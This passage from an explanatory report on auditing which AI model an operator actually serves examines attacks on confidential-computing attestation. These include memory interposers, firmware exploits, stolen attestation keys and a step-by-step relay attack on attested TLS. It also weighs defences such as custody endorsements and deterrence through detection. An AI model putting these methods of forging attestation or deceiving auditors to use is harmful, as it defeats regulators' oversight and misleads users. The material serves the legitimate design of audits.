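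An operator could modify the inference server to load a cheaper model but always report the digest of the audited weights. The server's changed measurement would normally reveal this, but DDRop lets the operator replace it with the expected one. The auditor then has no reason to believe the digest either. Revoking stolen keys wouldn't help, because the attestation report comes from a real chip whose key has never leaked.

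DDRop did less damage on AMD processors than on Intel's. De Meulemeester and colleagues could interfere with protected virtual machines on both, but they report forging attestation evidence only for Intel's TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* likewise describes the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP as "more limited". As far as this attack is concerned, an auditor therefore has somewhat better grounds for trusting a measurement from a current AMD server than one from an Intel server.

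None of these memory weaknesses has a simple software fix. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them it could not update the memory encryption on current processors through microcode, the low-level code that a manufacturer can change after sale. SC Media reports that DDRop has no simple patch either. Vulnerable servers will probably stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

### Attacks on AMD that need no interposer

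AMD's SEV-SNP looks worse once software attacks are included. In 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published two, Fabricked and Mior, that forge SEV-SNP attestation without anyone touching the memory modules. Both target the table of page owners, which the PSP fills in when the server starts. They divert some of the PSP's writes, so startup appears to succeed but leaves part of the table unprotected.

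The attacker has to control the hypervisor and the UEFI, the motherboard firmware that starts the machine. An operator controls both on its own servers. AMD's threat model treats both as untrusted, so these attacks violate a security guarantee AMD made. AMD therefore issued fixes for them, but declined to do so for the interposer attacks.

Schlüter and colleagues reported the Fabricked attack to AMD in August 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* dates the public disclosure to April 2026 and gives a success rate of 100 percent. The researchers confirmed the attack on Zen 5, and AMD also listed firmware updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4. Fabricked can make a malicious virtual machine pass as a trusted one. It can also turn on debug mode after a virtual machine has passed attestation, so even an accurate attestation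 report may offer no protection soon after the auditor receives it.

Mior, a separate flaw that the fix for Fabricked doesn't address, became public in November 2026. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that can read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers turned on debugging and used it to read and write the virtual machine's memory, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, they copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose reports then described the harmless software. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding turned on.

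An operator who can write to memory has another way to cheat. It could start the approved server, let it hash the audited weights and send the auditor a true report, then alter the running program to load different weights. The researchers did not try this with a language model, but it would break the assumption that a measured program keeps doing what its source code specifies.

Mior also needs a device such as a graphics card attached to the server, which AI servers normally have. The researchers tested the attack on one Zen 5 processor, an EPYC 9135. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be affected too, but they had no setup for testing them. AMD lists security firmware for Mior dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the platform firmware in December, so part of the fix was not yet available when the attack became public.

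Being able to patch these flaws helps auditors, because SEV-SNP attestation reports include the version of AMD's security firmware, and an auditor can refuse reports from machines that lack a known fix. An auditor has no equivalent version to require for the memory weakness. But patches only address reported flaws. Fabricked and Mior followed RMPocalypse, an October 2025 attack on the same table by some of the same researchers. Three successful attacks on one startup process in about thirteen months make it likely that more flaws remain. An operator who found one before it was reported could use it without leaving an interposer for an inspector to discover.

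Intel may have a better record here partly because researchers have scrutinized it less. Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to study Intel's equivalent startup checks, but gave up because the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented.

| Attack and date | Platform | Cost of parts | Missing guarantee | Conclusion the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, October 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Ciphertext that changes at every write | A valid SGX quote comes from a genuine enclave |
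| Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under $50 | Integrity and freshness | SGX memory is private and unaltered; an AMD measurement is true |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Ciphertext that changes at every write | On Intel, any TEE is running and the GPU belongs to this machine; on AMD, the server's keys are secret |
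| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 | Freshness | On TDX, the measurement describes the software that started |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | No special hardware | Correct setup of the page table of owners, until patched | The measurement is true and debug mode stays off |
| Mior, November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | An attached device, such as a graphics card | The same, through a separate flaw | The measurement is true and debug mode stays off |

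### What nobody has shown

No one appears to have published a physical attack that extracts the attestation key from an NVIDIA confidential computing GPU, or an interposer attack on the GPU's on-package memory. This memory sits beside the processor inside the same sealed component, so there is no socket where someone could insert an interposer. An attacker would probably need much more specialised equipment than the interposers described here.

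That is a weak reason for confidence in the GPU's own report. NVIDIA does not promise protection against physical attacks, and researchers may have started with the easier target. The old estimate of $170,000 for tapping a memory bus shows how quickly an apparent cost barrier can disappear. In any case, TEE.fail got false GPU evidence accepted on Intel machines without attacking the GPU.

Battering RAM falsified AMD's SEV-SNP attestation on DDR4, but neither TEE.fail nor DDRop appears to have done so on DDR5. The forged reports from current AMD processors came from software attacks that AMD can patch. A fully patched AMD server may therefore give an auditor better evidence than a comparable Intel server for now, although theft of a server's own keys would remain a problem on both.

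No one has publicly demonstrated a complete attack on one of the weight-auditing schemes from the first section, substituting another model and deceiving the auditor. Such an attack would probably take little further work, since those schemes depend on the same measurements and signatures that the researchers forged. Sustaining the fraud across thousands of servers for months would be harder, because employees might talk and the model's answers might reveal the substitution. There is also no public evidence that an AI company has used any of these attacks, but this is only mildly reassuring because few have yet faced an audit that would give them a reason to.

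## What changes when the adversary owns the data centre?

Every attack in the previous section requires the attacker to be able to open the server or control its firmware. Most attackers find that access hard to get, but an operator that owns its data centre already has it.

### A co-tenant, a technician and the owner

A co-tenant is another cloud customer whose virtual machine runs on the same server. Co-tenants can run any software in their own virtual machines, but they can't touch the hardware or choose the firmware. Confidential computing works best against this kind of attacker.

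A rogue technician can touch the hardware but has to hide the attack from their employer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs, describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres. An attacker would have to get equipment past these, install it on a live server and retrieve the data without colleagues noticing. By the same account, the attack itself takes only about 15 minutes, so the site's security provides most of the protection.

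The owner employs the guards.

| | Co-tenant | Rogue technician | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Its own virtual machine | Some servers, during a shift | Every part of every server |
| Time | As long as it rents | However long nobody is watching | Unlimited |
| Practice | On machines it rents or buys | On a machine bought privately | On spare servers identical to those in use |
| Firmware and maintenance | No control | Some access, which the employer may log | Full control, including the logs |
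| Who might notice | The cloud company | The employer and colleagues | Only its own staff, unless outsiders visit |

These attacks don't always work, so it helps to be able to practise and retry. One of the DDRop attacks succeeded in half of the attempts, and a technician might get only one chance. The owner can try again, replace any server it damages, and record the downtime as a repair. It can also perfect a method on spare machines before using it on one that the auditor checks. Because the owner controls the firmware, the software attacks on AMD are easier too. It can install malicious startup firmware across the fleet as if it were a routine update.

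Researchers who study chips as a tool of AI governance have asked for much more protection than vendors promise. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that hardware used this way must resist physical attacks by well-resourced actors, possibly including states. Current confidential computing chips fall far short of that standard.

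### What has to stay secret

A cloud customer mostly wants confidentiality, meaning that nobody else can read its data, whereas the auditor wants integrity, meaning that the operator's claims about its model are true. The operator already has the weights, and probably trained them, so it would learn nothing new by using an interposer to read them out of protected memory. Users may still want to keep their prompts from the operator, but that is separate from verifying which model answers them.

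The attestation key is only a few dozen bytes long, and the operator isn't supposed to know it even though it sits inside the operator's own machine. If the operator reads it, every report signed with it becomes worthless as evidence. The private keys that secure users' connections matter for a similar reason, because they show that an answer came from the attested machine.

Attestation therefore makes the auditor's check of integrity depend on keeping a secret. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that adding operators helps integrity but hurts confidentiality, because one honest operator can expose a wrong result when several run the same computation, while one dishonest operator can leak a secret that several hold. An auditor who relies on signatures alone has the confidentiality problem, since a single leaked key can be enough to forge them.

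### One stolen key in a fleet of 10,000 servers

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 Intel servers and has told the auditor that all of them serve the audited weights. The operator extracts the attestation key from server 1, loads a cheaper model on all 10,000 servers, turns off their TEEs, and signs every attestation report with that key.

An auditor who checks only that each signature leads back to Intel's root key will accept reports forged with a stolen key. The operator could buy one second-hand server and extract its key in a laboratory, without touching the data centre.

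The auditor can limit the use of a stolen attestation key by tying each key to one machine. The major TEEs all expose an identifier unique to the processor, as *TEE Anchor* explains. On AMD machines it appears in the attestation report, and on Intel machines in the certificate that comes with the quote. The manufacturer's certificate links the attestation key to that identifier, so a thief with server 1's key can only sign as server 1. Intel encrypts its identifier so that changing it would require Intel's involvement, according to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*.

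The auditor then needs a register of the 10,000 identifiers and a limit on how much each server can produce. Suppose, for illustration, that a server running the audited model can generate at most 20,000 tokens per second, or about 1.7 billion a day. If users' software records which identifier came with each answer, and the answers attributed to server 1 add up to 5 billion tokens in a day, other machines must have produced most of them. A random sample of connections would be enough to detect this. With this check in place, one stolen key can cover only about one ten-thousandth of the service.

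The operator would need 3,000 keys to cheat on 30 percent of the fleet. Extracting them at 15 minutes each would take 750 hours, which is about a month with one interposer running day and night, or a little over three days with ten. An owner with a maintenance crew could do this unnoticed, though an intruder could not. The limit still helps, because many people would have to know about the theft instead of two or three.

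An operator could buy cheap processors just for their keys and list them in the register as AI servers, so somebody has to confirm that each listed machine exists and is what the operator claims. The register also doesn't reveal attacks in which the genuine chip signs a false measurement, as with DDRop on Intel and the two software attacks on AMD, because the identifier in the report is correct. DDRop requires work on each server, but a software attack could spread through the whole fleet until the auditor insists on patched firmware.

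### Relaying

An operator may be able to deceive an auditor without stealing a key. It could run the audited weights on one server and send every challenge from the auditor there, while its other servers answer customers with a different model. The first server's report would be entirely accurate. This attack, called relaying, works whenever the auditor cannot tell that different machines are answering its challenges and the customers' requests.

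The public key k from the first section's procedure guards against this only on connections where the user's software checks the report and encrypts the prompt with k. An operator that can recognise the auditor's connections could treat them differently, so the checks need to run on real customers' connections.

Developers usually build the check into TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys and the server normally presents a certificate for its web address. Attested TLS adds an attestation report. In 2026, researchers showed that with several versions of attested TLS, the user can't be sure which machine is at the other end.

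*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes diversion attacks, in which an attacker redirects a connection to any server anywhere that runs the same software in a TEE. In the protocols it covers, the server sends an attestation report in place of the usual certificate, so the user learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. If one such TEE is compromised, an attacker could use it against every connection that relies on these protocols. The flaws affect Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard. Slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference, attribute the problem to the omission of the server's name from the measurement, which means a connection can end up in a different data centre.

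Diverting a user to a different server is not necessarily a problem for the auditor. If that server really is running the audited weights in an intact TEE, the answer still comes from the right model. *TEE Anchor* argues on similar grounds that diversion is only a threat when it leads to a machine that someone can physically attack. However, an operator who owns the data centre can physically attack every machine in it.

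The same research group also found relay attacks that work even after the diversion flaw is fixed. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found that none of the seven prevented relaying. The vulnerability has a CVE entry with a severity of 7.5 out of 10.

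Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, sets out two versions. If the report contains only a nonce, the attacker passes the user's nonce to a genuine server and passes the signed report back. If the report contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. It then proceeds like this:

1. The user connects to the attacker's machine, believing it to be the attested server.
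2. The attacker asks the genuine server for a report, which includes the server's public key.
3. The attacker forwards the report to the user and completes the handshake with the stolen private key.
4. The user's software accepts the report, and the attacker's machine reads the prompts and writes the answers.

The procedure in the first section combines a nonce with the server's public key, and this combination is one of the seven. It is safe only while the private key stays in the TEE.

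People in the field disagree about how serious this is. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the flaw lies in one way of binding attestation to a connection, not in the hardware. He works for Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software. *TEE Anchor* claims that well-designed versions of attested TLS fail only if a private key leaks, and that, software bugs aside, this requires a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues reply in effect that keys can leak in other ways, for example when a faulty random number generator makes them predictable. They also call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because its severity score is higher than those of other known flaws. That comparison is weak, since TEE.fail went unscored only because the vendors had declared physical attacks out of scope.

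The dispute hardly matters to an auditor checking an owner. TEE.fail has shown that someone with an interposer can read private keys from a running server, and an owner can attach one to its own hardware.

On 4 September 2026, Privasys, one of the affected vendors, switched to sending the report after the handshake, and Sardar knows of no attacks on that approach. Sardar and colleagues consider Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI system still vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies Meta's system as Private Processing, which Meta uses for WhatsApp. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) starts from the same problem, that a valid certificate and a valid report prove little if they belong to different machines. Its design, TLSLatch, has the TEE attest to a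 key used only for the current connection.

If the key changed with every connection, the owner could no longer steal one private key and use it for months, which would make relaying much harder. Changing the key would not help against a stolen attestation key, which lets the owner sign a false report for any connection. The IETF working draft *SEAT Use Cases* (2026) proposes to stop diversion by including an identifier that the infrastructure provider assigns to the machine. This is sensible for a cloud customer, but here the provider is the suspect, so someone else would have to vouch for the machine.

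### Would fear of being caught be enough?

So far the owner looks almost impossible to stop. But the auditor may not have to stop every fraud, because an AI company has a lot to lose if someone exposes one.

*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) formally defined the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. Cryptographers had mostly designed for opponents that follow the rules but snoop, or for opponents that will do anything. Aumann and Lindell thought the new definition described many companies and political actors, for which the embarrassment and bad press of being caught would be too damaging. A protocol has a deterrence factor ε, between 0 and 1, if it detects any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε. It doesn't have to prevent cheating, so an adversary that takes the risk may succeed.

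Their own protocol shows how such a check can work. One party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation, and the other picks one at random to open and inspect. The first party doesn't know in advance which copy will remain closed, so if it doctors one, it has a 50 percent chance of being caught. If there are ten copies and all but one are opened, the chance rises to 90 percent.

The auditor can use the same reasoning with money attached. Let p be the probability that the auditor detects the fraud, L the operator's loss if that happens, and G what it gains by cheating. An operator that cares only about the expected outcome will stay honest if

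p × L > G

The figures below are purely illustrative.

| Situation | Gain G | Loss L | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving a cheaper model, heavy penalty | $100 million | $2 billion | More than 5 percent |
| Serving a cheaper model, light penalty | $100 million | $150 million | More than 67 percent |
| Using an unapproved model to win a race | $10 billion | $5 billion | No probability is high enough |

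In the first case, the penalty is large enough to ruin the company, so even quite poor checks would be enough to deter fraud. Suppose that inspections have a 5 percent chance of exposing the fraud, tests of the model's answers another 5 percent, and whistleblowers 10 percent. If these chances are independent, the combined chance of exposure is about 19 percent, and the expected loss is $380 million against a gain of $100 million.

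Attestation raises the probability of detection, p, only when cheating leaves something for the auditor to detect. Once the operator has a stolen key, checking more attestation reports doesn't help. The auditor then has to detect the theft itself, notice too many answers under one identifier, find evidence in the answers' content, or learn of the cheating from people. The theft may take less than a day, and a later inspection would find a normal server.

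People probably contribute the most. Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer quoted in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, argues that a cloud company has no business reason to steal from its customers, since a single whistleblower could destroy it. An AI operator has much the same reason not to cheat, but Glaze was talking about a company whose business is hosting other people's data. An AI company's customers might not leave over a quantized model, in which case L depends mostly on what a regulator would do.

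Deterrence can fail even when L is nominally large. A company close to bankruptcy has little left to lose, and executives who will have moved on by the time of an investigation may not count the company's loss as their own. The operator also acts on its own estimate of p. An owner who has practised on spare machines may be confident that nobody will notice, and that confidence can undermine deterrence even if it is mistaken.

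An operator can also cheat on a small scale. Aumann and Lindell observe that an adversary who cheats one time in a hundred can be caught at most one time in a hundred, so they measure detection against actual attempts. An operator that sends 1 percent of its traffic to a cheaper model runs a smaller risk with each random sample, but it also saves only about 1 percent of what it would save by sending all of it. In a safety audit, the gain may not shrink in the same way, because giving one important customer an unapproved model could be worth a great deal while affecting a tiny share of the traffic.

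Detection also has to lead to a penalty. A memory fault or a botched update could also produce a mismatched digest, and the operator will say so. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) notes that in the basic covert model, the honest party can detect cheating but can't prove it to anyone else. In 2012, Asharov and Orlandi extended the model so that the honest party gets a proof that any third party can check. An auditor would want similar evidence, such as signed reports that attribute more output to one server than it could produce, or an interposer that inspectors find in a server. A suspicious pattern in the model's answers would be harder to defend before a regulator.

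A state may be the hardest operator to deter from cheating. It may value a lead in AI above avoiding any penalty that other countries can impose, and it can legally require its employees to stay silent. The US government already attaches gag orders to its national security letters, which demand records from companies. It issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The letters don't order anyone to swap an AI model, but a government with such powers could make whistleblowers much rarer, and the auditor would lose the check that is hardest for the operator to defeat.

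## Who can vouch for the machine if the owner is the suspect?

An auditor can't tell from an ordinary attestation report whether a server stands in a guarded cloud data centre or in the operator's own laboratory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives the example of Google, which publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines. Anyone with a TDX server can download that firmware and boot it in a basement. The resulting attestation looks exactly like one from Google Cloud, because Google signs nothing that ties the processor to its buildings.

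Intel and AMD supply isolation and measurement. The post argues that a third layer is missing, a custody endorsement, which is a signed statement of who physically controls a given machine. That statement has to come from someone who knows where the machine is.

The post also counts protection from tampering as part of this layer. But custody does not rule out tampering, because a company can truthfully sign that it controls a server in which it has just installed an interposer. An endorsement therefore helps an auditor only if the signer does not want to tamper with the machine and keeps out people who do.

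### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement

Intel has designed a custody endorsement for its own processors, the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). *Mind the Gap*, a blog post by Flashbots, which runs blockchain trading services inside TDX, explains the scheme, drawing on Intel's technical report. POE uses two identifiers. The processor registration ID (PRID) is permanent and unique to the chip. The platform instance identity (PIID) belongs to the whole server, which generates it on first boot and replaces it after a factory reset.

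A cloud company would use them like this.

1. The company records the PRIDs of the processors it buys in an inventory.
2. A new server starts and generates its PIID. Intel signs a manifest stating which processors make up the server with that PIID.
3. The company compares the manifest with its inventory, then signs a short file that names the PIID and the owner. This file is the endorsement.
4. When a confidential virtual machine on the server requests a quote, the hardware includes the PIID.
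5. The auditor checks the quote as usual and then looks for an endorsement of the same PIID, signed by a company the auditor trusts.

Suppose an operator says its service runs in a reputable cloud, but has actually bought a second-hand server and extracted its attestation key. The key can sign only under that server's identity (its PIID). The cloud company never endorsed that PIID, so the auditor rejects the quote even though Intel's certificates are valid.

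*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) is a draft description of the file format, written by three Intel engineers for the IETF, the internet standards body. It allows each file to cover one machine and one owner, preferably named by a web domain, and each file has start and end dates. The signer doesn't have to be the owner, and the format doesn't establish whose signature to trust, so the auditor has to decide that beforehand.

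A company that sells or retires a server should perform a factory reset, after which the old endorsement no longer matches the machine. In the forum post, Ritual's employee also presents the reset as a remedy for key theft, since quotes forged under the old identity would fail against current endorsements. But this works only if the auditor knows which endorsements are current. Bronk and colleagues define no way to withdraw a single endorsement within the format, and Intel's software makes each one valid for five years by default. A thief with the old key could present the old endorsement with a quote under the old PIID, and both signatures would still be valid. To prevent this, the signer could set short expiry dates, publish a list of withdrawn endorsements, or revoke the certificate behind a whole batch. Intel could also revoke the machine's own certificate.

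Someone could also take an endorsed server out of the building without resetting it. Flashbots notes that a stolen server keeps its PIID and can produce valid cloud attestations until the endorsement expires or somebody revokes it. A dishonest data centre could similarly pass endorsed machines to an accomplice.

POE is not yet in regular use. According to the Ritual employee's post, Intel had published the specification but no tools by around the middle of 2026. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by the moderator Benny_Intel on Intel's support forum, has since announced the first version of a tool that reads PIIDs and PRIDs from quotes, certificates and manifests, but doesn't list signing among its functions. No cloud company appears to have said publicly that it issues the endorsements, and AMD has announced no equivalent. Intel's own plans may be causing some of the delay, because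 it has described a later version that puts the endorsement inside the quote. That gives hosting companies a reason to wait instead of building a separate system they would soon discard.

### Tying the machine to its data centre

POE identifies a machine's owner but not the hypervisor running on it. Intel designed the PIID to stay the same through firmware updates so that cloud companies wouldn't have to sign new endorsements after every patch. Flashbots designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) with researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Imperial College London. DCEA also covers the software that starts the host.

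It relies on a trusted platform module, or TPM, a security component that records what a server loads at startup and signs the record. The TPM keeps this record in registers that software can extend but not overwrite. If a register holds R and the next component has hash h, the new value is

R′ = H(R ‖ h)

The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded, so a modified hypervisor produces a different value. Each TPM also has a permanent key with a certificate. In DCEA, the data centre's owner issues that certificate, confirming that the TPM belongs to one of its servers.

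If an auditor asked only for a TPM report and a TEE quote, a dishonest tenant could combine genuine reports from two machines. It would run the confidential virtual machine on its own server and forward TPM requests to a rented cloud server. DCEA is meant to stop this kind of relaying. *Proof of Cloud* describes the procedure for a rented Intel server on which the tenant installs its own hypervisor.

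1. The server starts under Intel TXT, a feature that measures the host's startup software and records the result in two TPM registers.
2. A virtual TPM, which serves the confidential virtual machine, creates a signing key that works only while those registers hold approved values.
3. The physical TPM signs a hash of the virtual TPM's public key.
4. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the same public key into its TEE quote.
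5. The auditor sends a nonce and receives both reports. It checks that the certificates are valid, that the key hashes match, and that the two records of what started agree.

The TPM's certificate and the processor's unique identifier distinguish one machine from another, whereas the matching startup records are the same on any two servers running the same software. According to Flashbots, a virtual machine in a basement would refer to a different signing key from the cloud server's, and the cloud server's key wouldn't work elsewhere. The researchers also give a formal proof that the scheme binds a workload to its location. Flashbots still suggests limiting reply times so that forwarding over a long distance becomes noticeable.

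For an AI auditor, the extra coverage matters most when an operator rents bare-metal servers, which come without the cloud company's hypervisor. The cloud company then guards the hardware, but the operator controls the software beneath the confidential virtual machine. From a POE, the auditor would learn which company owns the hardware but not what that software is. With DCEA, the auditor could insist on a hypervisor it has examined.

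DCEA would be especially useful on AMD servers, where the Fabricked and Mior attacks depended on control of the hypervisor and startup firmware. But DCEA needs registers that record what a virtual machine loads after launch, and AMD's SEV-SNP has none. Flashbots thinks developers could approximate them by putting hashes into the virtual machine's startup command. Arm's design has suitable registers, but no commercial server chip implements that design yet.

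The prototype runs on Google Cloud's bare-metal TDX servers, and the researchers report low overhead. Using DCEA more widely would require cloud companies to give customers access to the TPM and support measured boot. Some may refuse because doing so would complicate their operations and might reveal internal details.

### What the Proof of Cloud alliance does

A separate project, also called Proof of Cloud, keeps a registry of machines that people have checked. Four blockchain projects, Secret, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion, announced a joint effort on it when they responded to TEE.fail. The specification has three levels of checking:

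- At Level 1, human witnesses verify that a given provider controls specific TEE hardware.
- Level 2 adds cryptographic evidence from a TPM, using the DCEA design.
- Level 3 adds continuous monitoring.

Only Level 1 was operating when the Ritual employee assessed the project in 2026. The project's website could check quotes, but outsiders couldn't search the public hardware log promised in its charter. Somebody also has to verify each processor separately, which the employee said does not scale.

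Even so, Level 1 is interesting for an auditor because the evidence can come from someone other than the company that owns the machine. In principle, a witness with no stake in the operator could visit its building. At present, the witnesses confirm only who controls the hardware, which an auditor checking an owner already knows.

*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* suggests a simpler scheme than any of these, in which a cloud company publishes a list of its processors' identifiers and users check the identifier in a quote against it. The identifier would change whenever the company moved a running virtual machine to another server, so the auditor would need a new quote each time.

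### Renting from an independent cloud

A custody endorsement is most useful when the operator rents its servers from a company with no stake in the audit's result. DCEA explicitly assumes that the data centre is a "disinterested" third party. Imamura recommends that audit machines be kept by a neutral host with no reason to forge certificates for the AI company or to steal its confidential material.

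With endorsements, the operator gains nothing by buying servers to extract their keys. It would have to reach a machine inside the cloud company's building or persuade the cloud company to help. The endorsement covers only the CPU platform, but it also supports the evidence about the GPUs because the CPU's quote ties those GPUs to the machine.

The Ritual employee's post compares what the main providers offer. It is one practitioner's account, and it describes the situation around mid-2026.

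| Provider | What it signs about custody | Main gap for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | One document that covers both the host and the measurement | No memory encryption, so an AWS insider with physical access could defeat it |
| Microsoft Azure | A certificate for the virtual TPM, which shows that the machine runs in Azure | The TDX launch measurement covers Microsoft's own software layer, and outsiders can't match the running copy to its published source |
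| Google Cloud, ordinary confidential virtual machines | Nothing tied to the TDX or SEV-SNP report | The same report could come from a machine elsewhere |
| Google Confidential Space | A token from Google's verification service | It accepts only containers, which are packaged applications |
| OVH and OpenMetal, bare metal | Nothing | The same report could come from a machine elsewhere |

Flashbots notes that Google signs certificates for its virtual TPMs, and that these certificates name the virtual machine and the customer's project. But an ordinary TDX quote isn't linked to them. The Ritual employee had heard that Google was working on linking the two. He thinks that if Google also adopted POE, it would have the strongest combination of any large cloud, because it uses Intel's standard attestation without adding a proprietary layer.

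At least one network already relies on custody signatures. Secret Network, whose test network the WireTap researchers joined with a forged attestation, lets servers hosted on Azure join without manual approval. Servers hosted anywhere else need a whitelist entry or a vote. An AI auditor could similarly accept attestation automatically only from clouds it considers independent.

### Renting from an investor or affiliate

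Many large AI companies rent computers from their own shareholders. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A provider's endorsement is weaker when the provider owns part of its customer, but how much weaker depends on what else the provider has to lose.

In the previous section's deterrence calculation, an operator that stood to gain $100 million and lose $150 million stayed honest only if its chance of being caught was above 67 percent. Suppose the operator now needs help from its landlord, which would lose $2 billion of other business if the fraud came out. Together they would still gain $100 million but risk $2.15 billion, so as a rough estimate, a 4.7 percent chance of being caught would deter them.

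The landlord's shares don't change that total, only how the two companies divide the gains and losses. But the shares may lower the chance of detection. If an operator asked an unrelated landlord to let its technicians attach an interposer, the landlord might well report the request. A landlord with shares in the operator would hurt its own investment by reporting it.

The deterrent is much weaker if the landlord has no other customers. An AI company and its backers might set up a separate firm to own a single data centre and lease all of it to the AI company. That firm would have almost no outside business to lose, so the required detection probability would go back up to about 67 percent. Its signature would deter cheating hardly any more than the operator's own, even though it would appear to come from a third party.

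A POE would not reveal this. It names the owner but doesn't list the shareholders, the share of revenue that comes from one tenant, or the companies involved in running the site. Flashbots observes that different parties may make the hardware, run the facility where it is assembled, and maintain the management software, and that each could have reasons to exploit its position. An auditor would have to investigate these relationships and find out who employs the technicians with access to the server rooms.

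### When the operator owns the building

If the operator owns the data centre and signs the endorsement, the scheme becomes circular. The auditor doubts the attestation because the operator may have tampered with the machine, and the endorsement is only the operator's own statement that the machine belongs to it.

DCEA has the same problem, because the owner issues the certificates that identify the TPMs and can certify whatever hardware it likes. The formal proof doesn't help either, because it applies only if the attacker controls nothing but software and nobody has tampered with the processor or the TPM. An owner with an interposer doesn't meet those conditions. Measuring the hypervisor is also of limited use against an attack like DDRop, which alters memory through the hardware.

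Moving the servers into someone else's building doesn't necessarily fix this. In colocation, a customer installs its own servers in space rented from a data centre company. POE defines the owner as the entity that operationally controls the machine, which here would normally be the AI company. The format allows the data centre company to sign instead, but its signature would mean little if the AI company's engineers could open the servers unsupervised.

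Self-signed endorsements still have some value. They commit the operator to a fixed list of machines, which supports the register of 10,000 identifiers discussed in the previous section. If inspectors found that an endorsed "AI server" was a cheap processor on a shelf, the company's signature on the false entry might also help a regulator prove deception.

The auditor should also watch for resets. An owner can reset a server at any time and call it maintenance, after which the machine has a new identity and no history. If the operator can endorse the new PIID by itself, the auditor loses track of the machine. Requiring notice of every reset would at least let the auditor see when resets are unusually frequent.

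### When the operator also makes the chip or signs the attestation

With an Intel server, an outside manufacturer vouches for the processor even if the operator owns everything else. With some companies, the auditor doesn't have even that outside assurance.

Only AWS can issue a Nitro attestation, and its signature covers both the machine and the measurement. Relying on that signature was reasonable in the Attestable Audits prototype described in the first section, because Amazon was hosting someone else's audit. If the auditor were checking one of Amazon's own models, the suspect would be signing the entire report. The lack of memory encryption would also make it easier for someone with physical access to cheat.

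Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and runs its Gemini models on them in its own data centres. An auditor checking Gemini would have no independent manufacturer's signature for the AI chip, so Google would be vouching for the chip and the data centre as well as the model.

A chip designer may not need a physical attack. The Ritual employee's post speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root key material for every processor they ship, but it offers no direct evidence. Neither company would gain much by helping one AI operator cheat, but an operator that designed its own chips and kept copies of their keys could forge its own attestation.

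Apple has described how it protects its own machines in more detail than the others have. Its Private Cloud Compute service runs AI models for Apple's devices on servers built around Apple's chips. When Apple introduced the service in June 2024, it described a procedure that begins in manufacturing. Apple inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. It checks the server again on arrival at the data centre. Several Apple teams compare data from independent sources, and an observer not affiliated with Apple monitors the process. The server then receives a certificate for keys rooted in its Secure Enclave, the security processor within Apple's chips. Users' devices won't send data to a server whose certificate they can't validate.

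This procedure would make it much harder for a supplier or a single dishonest employee to slip a modified server into the fleet. It is less convincing against Apple itself, which designs the chip, runs the data centre and controls the certificates. Flashbots says the arrangement does not enable independent third-party verification. The outside observer helps, but users have only Apple's description of what the observer saw, and the certificate does not show whether the observer was satisfied. An auditor in the observer's position could fix this by signing a separate statement.

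### Letting the auditor sign

None of these schemes asks an AI auditor or regulator to vouch for the operator's machines. *Proof of Cloud* comes closest, suggesting that a trusted certifying authority could vouch for hardware on a company's own premises using hardware attestation, tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion detectors. It cites Apple's programme as an analogy. Applying the idea to AI audits is an inference, but POE's format would accommodate much of it because the signer and the owner can be different parties.

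It might work as follows.

1. An inspector opens the server, looks for interposers and other additions, and closes it with a tamper-evident seal.
2. The operator performs a factory reset while the inspector watches. If anyone stole the server's key earlier, that key now belongs to an identity the auditor will not endorse.
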